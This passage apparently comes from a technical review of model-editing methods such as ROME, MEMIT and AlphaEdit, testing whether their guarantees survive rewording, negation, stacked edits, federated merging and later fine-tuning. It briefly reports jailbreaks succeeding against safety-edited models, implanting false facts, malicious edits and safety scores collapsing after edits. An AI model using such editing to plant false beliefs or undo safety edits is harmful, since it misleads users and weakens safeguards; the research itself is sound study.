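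An edited model's behaviour can still vary when a request is reworded, because the new wording may lead the model to use other layers or directions. Jailbreaks, many of which are harmful requests in unusual wording, still succeeded against models edited with ROSI, and the results of the multilingual safety edit differed between languages.

### Asking real questions

Earlier tests of fact editing often reported success rates close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined how much of that success depended on how researchers ran the tests. They built a benchmark called QAEdit from 19,249 factual questions in three collections and had GPT-4 paraphrase each one. They then edited models to correct wrong answers, applying each edit separately to the original model.

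The usual tests repeat the exact prompt from the edit. They feed the model the correct answer word by word as it responds, so an early mistake can't affect later words, and they cut the response off at the length of the correct answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues instead added an instruction to answer the question, let the model generate its answer and stop by itself, and had another language model judge the result.

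On Llama 2 7B Chat, average success across six methods was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. Two methods that store edits in separate modules lowered this average, scoring 1.2% and 21.6%. The next table compares a corrected version of ROME and MEMIT with FT-M, a gradient baseline that fine-tunes one part of the model on the new answer. Its figures are percentages from the more realistic test.

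| Model | Method | Original question | Paraphrase | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Fine-tuning | 61.1 | 56.0 | 84.8 |
| | ROME | 58.5 | 41.1 | 92.9 |
| | MEMIT | 55.2 | 45.0 | 88.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Fine-tuning | 56.2 | 50.3 | 94.3 |
| | ROME | 55.5 | 43.5 | 95.9 |
| | MEMIT | 56.3 | 48.5 | 93.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | 56.0 | 57.6 | 61.0 |
| | ROME | 69.1 | 57.0 | 92.0 |
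| | MEMIT | 64.9 | 56.6 | 88.1 |

Fine-tuning lost less accuracy when the question was reworded, and it did best on paraphrases for all three models, though only barely for Llama 3. There it also changed far more unrelated answers than either edit did. On ZsRE, an older benchmark, ROME and MEMIT handled paraphrases better than fine-tuning did on every model.

Much of the drop from scores on the usual tests has causes other than rewording. Yang, Sun and colleagues tested Llama 3 on 3,000 questions, changing the test one step at a time. ROME's score fell from 98.5% to 93.0% when they added the instruction, to 85.1% when the model had to continue from its own output, and to 78.3% under stricter judging. The largest fall, to 55.6%, came when they let the model decide when to stop. Fine-tuning fell similarly, from 100% to 52.8%.

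Models often gave the right answer and then added text that made it wrong, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". This may be fairly easy to fix. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that earlier editing code left out the token that marks the end of an answer, and they add it for every method they test.

### Negated questions

An edit can also affect a prompt with the opposite meaning. Suppose an editor changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and the same sentence ending in "is not" produce the same key at "Darrieux", so the edit adds the same vector there in both cases. Later layers can still take the "not" into account, but the edit does nothing to make them do so.

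This depends on the model processing text from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in missing words using the text on both sides. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the representation of every subject token in such a model depends partly on the words that follow the subject. A later "not" could therefore change the key.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested negation with nine editing methods, two models and four datasets, making 2,000 edits in each case. They counted how often the model completed a prompt with exactly the edited answer, such as "English". They also did the reverse, where they edited in the statement "is not English" and then asked what the language is. In a third test, they asked the model whether the new fact was true or false. The results for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B were as follows, in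 per cent.

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 83.0 | 76.5 |
| ZsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 70.9 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 73.2 | 33.5 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 36.2 | 65.8 |

A model that had learned the fact should score low in the two middle columns. On three datasets, the edited model usually gave the edited answer even when that answer contradicted the edit. On Wiki-CounterFact, however, it rarely gave the edited answer to a negated prompt, and it judged the new facts true about as often as it could complete them. Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that every method collapses on every dataset.

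They explain the failures by comparing editing with adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Both methods search for a small change that produces a chosen output. The editing objective doesn't penalise the output "English" when it is wrong, so the edit may install a shortcut from the name to the word. The true-or-false results fit this account, since the new value was chosen to make "English" more likely, not "true". But the true-or-false prompt also puts an instruction before the subject, which changes the key, so some of that loss may occur because the edit doesn't transfer to the changed key.

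The experiments don't include a fine-tuned model, so they can't show whether gradient training handles negation better. Fine-tuning on the single sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" wouldn't penalise the shortcut either. Some of the trouble also comes from the models themselves. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models misclassify negated text even without editing. Inserting 1,000 negated facts with AlphaEdit improved their performance on negated examples only slightly.

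### Does gradient training generalise better?

Yang, Tang and colleagues argue that researchers have often run the fine-tuning baseline badly, by training on each fact until the model learns it before moving on to the next. They instead used the standard procedure of several passes through all the facts in small batches, and trained only one well-chosen part of the model. After 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with facts from ZsRE, the fine-tuned model gave the new answer to 99.0% of original questions and 75.8% of paraphrases, compared with 64.5% and 40.6% for AlphaEdit. Interference between so many edits probably lowered AlphaEdit's scores, so the gap isn't due to rewording alone.

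Even so, nearly perfect results on the training questions didn't guarantee good results on paraphrases. When Yang, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned another model on 1,000 QAEdit questions, it answered 96.3% of the originals correctly but only 40.7% of the paraphrases. Training all the weights of Llama 3 on facts from CounterFact raised the paraphrase score to 95.1%, but its average score on general tests fell from 57.3% to 31.5%.

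The training data seems to matter at least as much as the use of gradients. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For fine-tuning, they used a description of each fact to generate 40,000 varied documents consistent with it, such as news articles and textbooks, and mixed these with ordinary web text. For AlphaEdit, they split the same description into single-sentence edits.

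They then gave the models tasks that involved the fact only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The fine-tuned models often used the new fact unless it was plainly absurd, while the models edited with AlphaEdit generally didn't. A major reason fine-tuning succeeded was that the documents were varied, and it did less well when it used only paraphrases of the description. But the fine-tuned models weren't fully consistent. One that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, then identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

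### Adding more keys and prompts

If a guarantee for one key is too narrow, an editor can require the full change for two paraphrases, Δk₁ = r and Δk₂ = r. Then Δ(ak₁ + (1 − a)k₂) = r for any number a, so the guarantee also covers every key on the line through k₁ and k₂.

These requirements can conflict. In the earlier example, Pk = (0, 0.8) and Pk′ = (0, 0.6) point the same way, so any edit that respects the protected key changes the output for k′ by three quarters as much as the output for k. The best least-squares compromise gives k 112% of the intended change and k′ 84%. Real keys have thousands of entries, which makes it easier to satisfy both requirements, but two nearly parallel keys may still require a very large edit.

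Covering a broader set of wordings helps in practice. Yan and colleagues trained a small added module to move the keys of rephrased subjects towards the edited key. With this module, ROME's success on rephrased subjects rose from 61.0% to 88.0% for wordings used in training, but only from 62.6% to 75.5% for new ones. The share of related facts left intact fell slightly, from 96.1% to 94.6%. For fine-tuning on Llama 3, Yang, Tang and colleagues added five versions of each CounterFact prompt with random text in front, which raised the paraphrase score from 33.2% to 50.9%.

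None of this gives a proof for every prompt with the same meaning. A proof needs a definite set of inputs, and researchers have no agreed formal definition of when two prompts mean the same thing. They can run the model on a finite list of paraphrases, or use a mathematical substitute for meaning, such as a region of vectors around an input. Either approach could support a sound guarantee for the inputs it covers, but a user may word the request in a way that neither covers.

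Benchmarks define paraphrase differently. QAEdit uses GPT-4's rewordings of questions, some of them checked by humans. Yang, Tang and colleagues describe CounterFact's paraphrases as the original prompts with irrelevant text in front. The choice of benchmark can determine which method looks better. After 3,000 edits to Llama 3, fine-tuning without the added prompts beat AlphaEdit by 35 percentage points on ZsRE's reworded questions but lost to it by 7 points on CounterFact's paraphrases.

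## Does the guarantee hold when edits are combined?

People rarely make only one edit to a model, and each edited layer works together with many others. A guarantee proved for a single edit can therefore fail after a later edit to the same matrix or a change elsewhere in the network.

### Adding fact edits

Edits with exact null-space constraints can be combined without losing the guarantee, provided that they all use the same protected keys K₀. If Δ₁K₀ = 0 and Δ₂K₀ = 0, then (Δ₁ + Δ₂)K₀ = 0, and the same holds for any number of edits in any order.

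When the constraints are only approximate, the leakage adds up too. If 2,000 edits leak equally and in the same direction, the total leakage is 2,000 times that of one edit. If they leak equally but in orthogonal directions, the total is about 45 times (√2,000) that of one edit. The leakage could also cancel, but the constraint gives no reason to expect this.

Later edits can also damage facts that earlier edits inserted. For the key k₁ of the first new fact, two edits together add r₁ + Δ₂k₁, and protecting K₀ doesn't guarantee that Δ₂k₁ is zero. In the earlier example, where (1, 0) is the only protected key, an edit that adds r₂ for the key (0.8, 0.6) also adds 1.33r₂ for (0.6, 0.8).

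AlphaEdit discourages this with a penalty on changes to the outputs for earlier edited keys. EvoEdit, the method of Lyu and colleagues, forbids it by shrinking the projector after each edit:

new P = P − QQᵀ

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unprotected parts of the keys just edited. Lyu and colleagues prove that, without a threshold, the new projector maps the original protected keys and every key edited so far to zero. With a threshold, they bound the projector's error, but the bound can reach 1, the largest possible difference between two projectors.

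This protection uses up one free dimension for each new fact, so the 10,384 free dimensions in the earlier GPT-J example have room for at most that many facts with independent keys. The edits get larger well before those dimensions run out. For a key that points in a random direction, the length of Pk is roughly the square root of the share of dimensions still free, so with 1% free, the edit must be about ten times as large as an unprotected one.

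EvoEdit's shrinking projector helps a lot in practice. When Lyu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B one at a time, accuracy on the first 100 facts fell by 53% with AlphaEdit and by 2% with EvoEdit. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, the model preferred the new fact in 98.3% of cases with EvoEdit, 94.0% with fine-tuning and 66.8% with AlphaEdit. It preferred the correct answer about related subjects in 63.9% of cases with EvoEdit, 38.2% with fine-tuning and 51.8% with AlphaEdit. Fine-tuning therefore stored more of the new facts than AlphaEdit but preserved fewer of the facts about related subjects.

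### Removing two directions

A second directional edit can undo the guarantee of the first. Suppose an editor removes the direction a from a layer's output, so that each output z satisfies aᵀz = 0, and then removes b. The output becomes z − (bᵀz)b, and its projection onto a is −(aᵀb)(bᵀz). Unless a and b are orthogonal or parallel, that projection is nonzero for some outputs.

For example, let a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the original output be (2, 1, 5).

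| Edit | Output | Projection onto a | Projection onto b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 5) | 2 | 2 |
| Remove a, then b | (−0.48, 0.36, 5) | −0.48 | 0 |
| Remove b, then a | (0, −0.6, 5) | 0 | −0.48 |
| Compute both changes from the original weights and add them | (−1.2, −0.6, 5) | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Remove the span of a and b | (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 |

Only the last edit gives both guarantees. It uses perpendicular unit vectors that span the same plane as a and b, here (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), as the columns of U, and removes both at once by replacing W with (I − UUᵀ)W. Repeatedly removing a and then b gets closer to this result but never reaches it, because each removal after the first multiplies what remains in the plane by 0.6, the cosine similarity of a and b.

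Directional edits and fact edits can also interfere. A fact edit adds multiples of r to the layer's output, so it brings back a component along a removed direction d unless dᵀr = 0. If the fact edit comes first, removing d changes the output for every protected key whose output had a component along d. To keep both guarantees, an editor can remove d first, treat the resulting outputs as the ones to preserve, and then insert only facts whose r has no component along d.

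Order matters for other kinds of change as well. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations of fact editing, unlearning and compression, which deletes weights or stores them in fewer bits. Compression weakened edits made with MEMIT, LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning. Deleting weights generally did less harm before editing than after. Of two methods for reducing the number of bits, one worked better before editing and the other after. These results are unsurprising, because compression changes the entries of W′ without regard to any condition the editor imposed on them.

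### Thousands of edits

Liu and colleagues often found more leakage with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, with or without a penalty on changes to earlier edited keys. Yet the penalty greatly improved the model's general abilities after many edits, which is odd because it protects only the facts added by earlier edits.

Their explanation is a theorem about the size of the total weight change. Let H be the sum of kkᵀ over all earlier edited keys k. For one new fact, a version of MEMIT that takes this history into account makes the edit

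Δ = rkᵀ(kkᵀ + H + wC)⁻¹

Ordinary MEMIT leaves out H. Including it steers each edit away from the keys of earlier ones, so the edits overlap less. Liu and colleagues prove that including H reduces the Frobenius norm of the sum of all the edits. They assume that the edits never conflict, meaning that the Frobenius inner product of any two weight changes is non-negative.

The theorem compares the sizes of two weight changes but doesn't bound the leakage of either. A smaller change can leak more than a larger one if it points in a worse direction. The assumption can also fail in ordinary cases, such as when two facts about one subject, like the Space Needle, share a key.

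Liu and colleagues tested what happens when many edits share a token. They moved the edits from the subject to the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". After 300 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new fact was the model's top answer in 54.7% of cases, compared with 96.8% for edits at the subject. After 2,000 edits, the figures were 0% and 95.6%.

BetaEdit puts MEMIT's leakage penalty back into AlphaEdit's objective and recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits to cover the facts inserted so far. After 10,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time, Llama 3 8B gave the new fact as its top answer in 73.2% of cases with BetaEdit and in none with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, although all three methods took earlier edits into account. At 5,000 edits, MEMIT still scored 87.1% while AlphaEdit had already fallen to zero, so MEMIT's penalty worked for longer than AlphaEdit's constraint.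 BetaEdit needed both changes, since removing either one left Llama 3 at zero by 5,000 edits.

Even BetaEdit didn't preserve the model's other facts well. The share of unrelated prompts for which Llama 3's top answer was correct fell from 21.8% to 10.2% over the 10,000 edits. For Qwen3 4B, it fell from 14.0% to 3.8%.

### Growing weights

A null-space constraint doesn't limit the size of an edit, because if ΔK₀ = 0, then 100ΔK₀ = 0 too. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) found that the norms of the edited matrices in Llama 3 8B grew throughout a run of 10,000 edits, roughly doubling with AlphaEdit and increasing more than tenfold with MEMIT.

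Larger matrices write longer vectors into the residual stream, which can outweigh the contributions of other layers. On Wikipedia text, the MLP in layer 8 originally supplied about 1% of the total length of all vectors written to the stream. After the edits, it supplied 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT, where the five edited layers together supplied 85%. AlphaEdit's protected keys also come from Wikipedia, and an exact constraint would have left the layer's outputs for those keys unchanged. The growth under AlphaEdit therefore probably reflects leakage, keys outside the sample, or both.

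Part of the problem comes from the new values, which the algebra takes as given. AlphaEdit's numerical search for a new value keeps raising the probability of the new fact even after it has become the top answer. Llama 3 gave edited facts an average probability of 75%, compared with 49% for facts it learned in training. When Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues stopped the search as soon as the new fact came first in every test context, AlphaEdit's success after 10,000 edits rose from 72.7% to 88.4%. They also added early stopping and a penalty on the norm of the weight change to MEMIT, and could then make 10,000 edits without a noticeable loss on general tests.

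### Merging edits from different parties

Several hospitals might each want to correct a shared model without revealing their edits to each other. If each hospital sends an edit that satisfies ΔᵢK₀ = 0, a server can add or average the edits and the constraint still holds. But an established method for merging MEMIT edits first multiplies each edit by a matrix Mᵢ computed from that hospital's keys, which can break the constraint.

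For example, let (1, 0) be the protected key, and suppose two parties send the edits r₁(0, 1.25) and r₂(0, 1.25). Each edit gives zero for (1, 0). Suppose also that M₁ turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.2) and M₂ turns it into (0.5, −0.2). The merged edit then changes the protected output by 0.25r₁ − 0.25r₂, which is zero only if both parties wanted the same change (r₁ = r₂).

In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) measured this effect by dividing 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among ten simulated parties. Each party's edit lay almost entirely within AlphaEdit's thresholded null space, but the part of the merged edit outside that space had 14% of the merged edit's norm. The success rate was 97.1% when one editor made all the changes, 93.8% with two parties, 87.3% with five, and 79.7% with ten.

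Simple averaging kept the merged edit inside the null space, but its success rate was only 31.2% because averaging divided each party's contribution by ten. Adding the edits without dividing raised the success rate to 51.2% but disturbed more related facts. The preservation guarantee held in both cases, but neither merged edit was very useful.

Sugawara and Okada's solution is a merging formula that matches AlphaEdit's own. Each party sends its edit Δᵢ and the matrix PAᵢP, where Aᵢ is the sum of kkᵀ over its edited keys. The server computes

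Δ = [Σ Δᵢ(PAᵢP + ρI)] × (Σ PAᵢP + ρI)⁻¹

The first bracket undoes the scaling that each party applied using only its own keys, and the final inverse applies one scaling based on everyone's keys. The result provably equals the edit that a single editor would make with all the facts, provided every party computed its keys on the same version of the model. In the experiment with ten parties, success rose to 94.7%, and the merged edit stayed inside the null space to within measurement error. That null space still includes directions with small nonzero eigenvalues, so the merged edit can leak as much as an ordinary AlphaEdit edit.

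The condition about model versions explains most of the remaining gap. Each party edited five layers in order, and its edits to the lower layers changed the keys it then computed for the higher ones. The merged weight change differed from the single editor's weight change by 45% of the norm of the single editor's change. When Sugawara and Okada edited only one layer, the difference was under 2%.

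### How one edited layer moves the keys of the next

This problem affects a single editor too. Editing an early layer changes the residual stream, from which later layers compute their keys. If a key moves from k to k′, the total change in a later layer's output is

W′k′ − Wk = Δk + W′(k′ − k)

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) uses this decomposition to separate the effect of new weights from the effect of moving keys. A null-space constraint makes the first term zero for a protected key but does not limit the second. In the running example, if the protected key moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), the edit r(0, 1.25) adds 0.125r to an output it was meant to leave unchanged.

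The keys do not change if the editor protects every token of a prompt exactly at every edited layer, as in the earlier argument about short lists. AlphaEdit protects a large sample only approximately, so leakage at the first edited layer can change the sampled keys at the next. An editor could recompute the sample after each layer, but computing these statistics for Llama 3 8B takes about 56 hours on one GPU, according to *LOKI* (2026). Even a recomputed sample would only preserve the outputs for keys that had already changed.

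Some experiments show that edits shift a model's activations. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) shows that 3,000 AlphaEdit edits visibly shifted Llama 3 8B's activations for 1,000 factual prompts, although the size of the shift is hard to judge from a two-dimensional plot. The method in *FisherEdit* (2026) disturbed neighbouring prompts less than AlphaEdit did at the first of five edited layers in Olmo 3 7B, but its advantage had narrowed by the last. The paper attributes this to changes from the earlier edited layers.

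Editing several layers can harm the new facts as well as the protected ones. Multi-layer methods choose a target for the last edited layer, then update the layers in order from the first, assigning each an equal share of the change still needed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOW-KE*, found that about a third of the intended change never reached the last layer when they used AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B. Each layer's update produced less than its share because the formula also had to limit side effects, and later layers then weakened and distorted the change it did produce.

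Checking an edit layer by layer can miss the combined effect. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) studied a case where MEMIT edits made a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether its answers were right. The full edit, which changed weights in five layers, reduced a related measure of dispersion by 38%. Each layer's changes had almost no effect when applied alone, and their separate effects added up to only about 3%.

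### Normalisation after the edited layer

Some models, including Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1, apply RMSNorm to a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026). If the output y has zero projection onto a direction d, RMSNorm's learned scales g can make that projection nonzero, because dᵀy = 0 does not imply dᵀdiag(g)y = 0. Dividing by the root mean square does not have this effect.

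For d = (0.6, 0.8), the vector y = (0.8, −0.6) has no component along d. Scaling its entries by 1 and 2 gives (0.8, −1.2), whose projection onto d is 0.48 − 0.96 = −0.48. The correct condition for a model that applies such scales, g, is therefore dᵀdiag(g)W′ = 0. Checking dᵀW′ = 0 shows only that the output has no component along d before scaling.

Fact edits behave differently: they retain exact preservation but lose the intended change for the new fact. If Δk = 0, then (W + Δ)k = Wk, so the normalisation step receives the same vector as before and produces the same result. For the new fact, however, the stream no longer receives r, and a larger r may not help because RMSNorm limits the length of its output.

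Suresh and Hariharan blame this normalisation step for AlphaEdit's failure on Gemma 2 2B, where only 45.3% of CounterFact edits succeeded. Accuracy on edited facts from ZsRE fell from 10.9% before editing to 0.4% afterwards. They suggest that normalisation may also invalidate the preservation guarantee, but it can do so only to the extent that the guarantee was already approximate. They leave open whether normalisation is the only cause of the failure.

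### Reproducing AlphaEdit

The same study is the most thorough independent test of AlphaEdit over long runs. Suresh and Hariharan used the original code and made edits in batches of 100. After 2,000 edits, their results for new facts, paraphrases and related facts closely matched the published ones on all three models used in the original paper. They then continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives the percentage of CounterFact edits for which the model preferred the new fact to the old one.

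| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

This test compares two answers, so a model that had lost all relevant information would score about 50%. All four models scored close to 50% at 5,000 edits, on both related and new facts. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up by then. That doesn't explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely, and they say the recovery could be an artefact of the evaluation.

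Other results also cast doubt on the drop at 5,000 edits. Llama 3 8B still scored 0.86 on a sentiment test, down from 0.98, and 0.52 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, down from 0.61. By 10,000 edits, those scores had fallen to 0.38 and 0.11, while its success on new facts had partly recovered. It would be strange for a model to lose its edits while keeping its general abilities, then regain many of the edits as those abilities collapsed. Liu and colleagues also report 95.9% for AlphaEdit on GPT-J at 5,000 edits, using a stricter test. The evidence for serious damage by 10,000 edits is better, at least for Llama 3 8B, because the success rate of 69.4% is close to the 66.8% and 72.7% found for the same model and batch size in the studies of EvoEdit and norm growth.

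Among newer models, AlphaEdit inserted 99.8% of facts into Qwen2.5 3B while barely affecting related ones, but it had almost no measurable effect on Phi-3. The unedited Phi-3 already gave "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly equal, tiny probabilities as the capital of France, so the test was a poor measure of the edit's effect. Suresh and Hariharan also suspect that Phi-3's unusual arrangement of weight matrices made the method target the wrong layer or token, but they haven't confirmed this.

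Safety scores fell abruptly on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. A good model refuses only the unsafe ones. Llama 3 8B scored 0.84 both before editing and after 5,000 edits, then 0.33 at 6,000 and at every later checkpoint. The edits concerned ordinary facts, so a developer who tested only those facts and their neighbours would have had no direct warning. A model that treated every request the same way would score a constant 0.33, if the test set is balanced and the score averages over both kinds of request. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the model had begun to answer everything, refuse everything or write nonsense.

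The original code's text-generation routine appears to misalign prompts of different lengths in the same batch. Replacing it seemed to fix the output of the unedited models, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text, even after 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the editing or another fault in the code was responsible. The scores for new facts come from probabilities, not generated text, but any test that relies on written answers is harder to interpret. Multiplying the accumulated weight changes by K₀ at each checkpoint would have shown directly whether the constraint was failing, but their results don't include that calculation.

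## Does the guarantee survive later fine-tuning?

Developers often fine-tune an edited model, for example to teach it a company's procedures. A guarantee about the edited weights doesn't automatically apply to the fine-tuned ones. Algebra gives the exact change at each edited layer, but only experiments can show how much of the edited behaviour survives.

### What further training adds

A directional edit leaves a layer with weights W′ for which dᵀW′ = 0. If later training adds δ to these weights, the projection of the new output onto d is

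dᵀ(W′ + δ)x = dᵀδx

The projection that fine-tuning restores, dᵀδx, has magnitude at most ‖δᵀd‖‖x‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and this is at most ‖δ‖‖x‖. In the earlier two-by-two example, the input x = (1, 1) had a projection of 2.0 before the edit. If ‖δ‖ = 0.1, fine-tuning can restore at most 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. It restores nothing if every column of δ is perpendicular to d.

Anyone with the fine-tuned weights can compute ‖δᵀd‖, but nobody can promise its value in advance unless whoever trains the model accepts a limit on δ. If an editor removed d from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, later training could also return a little of it through each one, and these small amounts can add up.

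The training data need not have anything to do with the removed concept. For one example with layer input x₁, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is gx₁ᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. A step of size η therefore adds δ = −ηgx₁ᵀ, and the projection that returns for another input x is

−η(dᵀg)(x₁ᵀx)

This is nonzero whenever changing the output along d would affect the training loss and the two inputs overlap.

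Multiplying the new weights by I − ddᵀ restores the identity exactly but may not restore the behaviour, because the model may have learned to use other directions during training. A fact edit is harder to reapply, since adding Δ a second time would change the output for the key k by another r. The editor would have to measure the layer's current output and compute a new edit.

### Edited facts after fine-tuning

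In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. They inserted facts into a model and then fine-tuned it on unrelated questions. The table shows the success rate (%) for 1,000 ZsRE edits before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions.

| Model | Editing method | Before | After LoRA | After training all weights |
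|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Most edits decayed, but by very different amounts. LoRA nearly halved AlphaEdit's success on Llama 2. Fine-tuning all the weights hardly affected AlphaEdit or MEMIT on GPT-J, and it slightly improved MEMIT's results on GPT-2 XL. Cheng and colleagues attribute such improvements to conflicts between edits. One edit may suppress a word that another needs, and the second can start working once fine-tuning erases the first.

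Fine-tuning that removes an edit doesn't necessarily restore the original answer. One edit made a model say that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove a malicious edit may therefore end up with a different error.

The exact losses are uncertain because some of the study's figures conflict. For 10,000 CounterFact edits made to GPT-J with MEMIT, LoRA fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 4.8 percentage points from 99.1%, but 22.4% of the previously successful edits are also reported as lost. The two figures can't both be right under the same criterion, because only 0.9% of the edits had failed before fine-tuning, too few to offset those losses even if all of them later succeeded.

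AlphaEdit usually lost more edit performance than MEMIT under LoRA, partly because it often started with more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite the null space where AlphaEdit stores its edits, because the training loss doesn't depend on that space. This seems to conflict with the gradient formula. A step of plain gradient descent changes the layer's output only for inputs that overlap with the training inputs, so if the training inputs have no component in the null space, the step doesn't change the weights there.

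A better explanation may be that AlphaEdit's update acts only on Pk, the unprotected part of the key. If Pk is short, a small shift in the key during training can weaken the edit a lot, just as a small shift from rewording the prompt can.

### Freezing the edited layers

Fine-tuning can change an edited model's behaviour without changing the edited weights. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned only the layers they hadn't edited. Every identity about the edited matrices still held, but the share of cases in which the model preferred the new fact fell from 100% to 60.3%. When they trained only the edited layers, the share fell to 57.8%.

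They conclude that training some of the layers erases more of the edits than training all of them, because they list a success rate of 90.6% after training all layers. That conclusion is doubtful because their main results for the same model, editing method and number of edits are between 48.6% and 56.9%, and those results list 90.6% for a different model, GPT-2 XL.

Whether the guarantee survives should depend on which layers are frozen. If training changes only layers after the last edited one, the edited layers receive exactly the same inputs as before for every prompt, so their outputs don't change. Training earlier layers can change the keys even when the edited matrices are frozen.

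Results from Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fit this account. They edited an early layer of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, then trained only the layers beyond a chosen depth. More edited facts survived when training started at a deeper layer. When they trained only the layers beyond the 40th, edited facts survived about as well as facts from the model's original training. Freezing the earlier layers preserves the edited layer's outputs but doesn't guarantee the model's answer, because later layers can still learn to respond differently to those outputs.

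Without freezing, edited facts were generally more fragile. Wen and Zhang inserted false facts, such as that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5, and tracked 100 original facts they hadn't edited. They then fine-tuned the model in four ways: on web text, other facts, film review classification and instruction following. Editing had already reduced the share of original facts the model answered correctly from 100% to about 80%, and it stayed there after fine-tuning. Edited facts usually did worse, and those inserted with ROME or MEMIT did worst in three of the four cases. The exception was training on other facts in the same format as the edits, where ROME's edits lasted best.

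Part of this gap may come from the choice of facts rather than from the editing. The inserted facts were false and replaced answers the model had given with high confidence. A fairer comparison would insert true facts that the model didn't already know.

### Erased images that return

Image generators provide the best evidence that a closed-form edit can outlast a trained one. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) used seven methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned it on images of other concepts of the same kind, such as other celebrities. The next table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier still recognised the erased concept, for four of the methods.

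| Method | How it erases | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Objects, before fine-tuning | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Training | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| EraseDiff | Training | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| MACE | Formula and training | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | Formula | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Harmless fine-tuning almost completely reversed some erasures made by training but had little effect on UCE's closed-form edits. MACE, which combines a formula with LoRA training, fell between the two. In a smaller test with ten celebrities, 20 training steps on 250 images started to bring back what MACE had erased.

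After fine-tuning, some concepts that UCE had erased reappeared in response to prompts for something else, as when a request for an aeroplane produces a car. UCE was also poor at removing unsafe content in the first place, so fine-tuning had little erasure to undo. Another classifier labelled 64.9% of its images as unsafe before fine-tuning and 67.0% afterwards.

Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE's erasures last because it maps the erased name to a general term within the cross-attention matrices. In their tests, erased concepts did not return after LoRA fine-tuning, and returned only slightly after training either all the weights or the cross-attention matrices alone. Training on other names should also affect an erased name only where their text vectors overlap. But editing the cross-attention matrices can't be the whole explanation, because ESD can edit them too and its erasures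 still failed.

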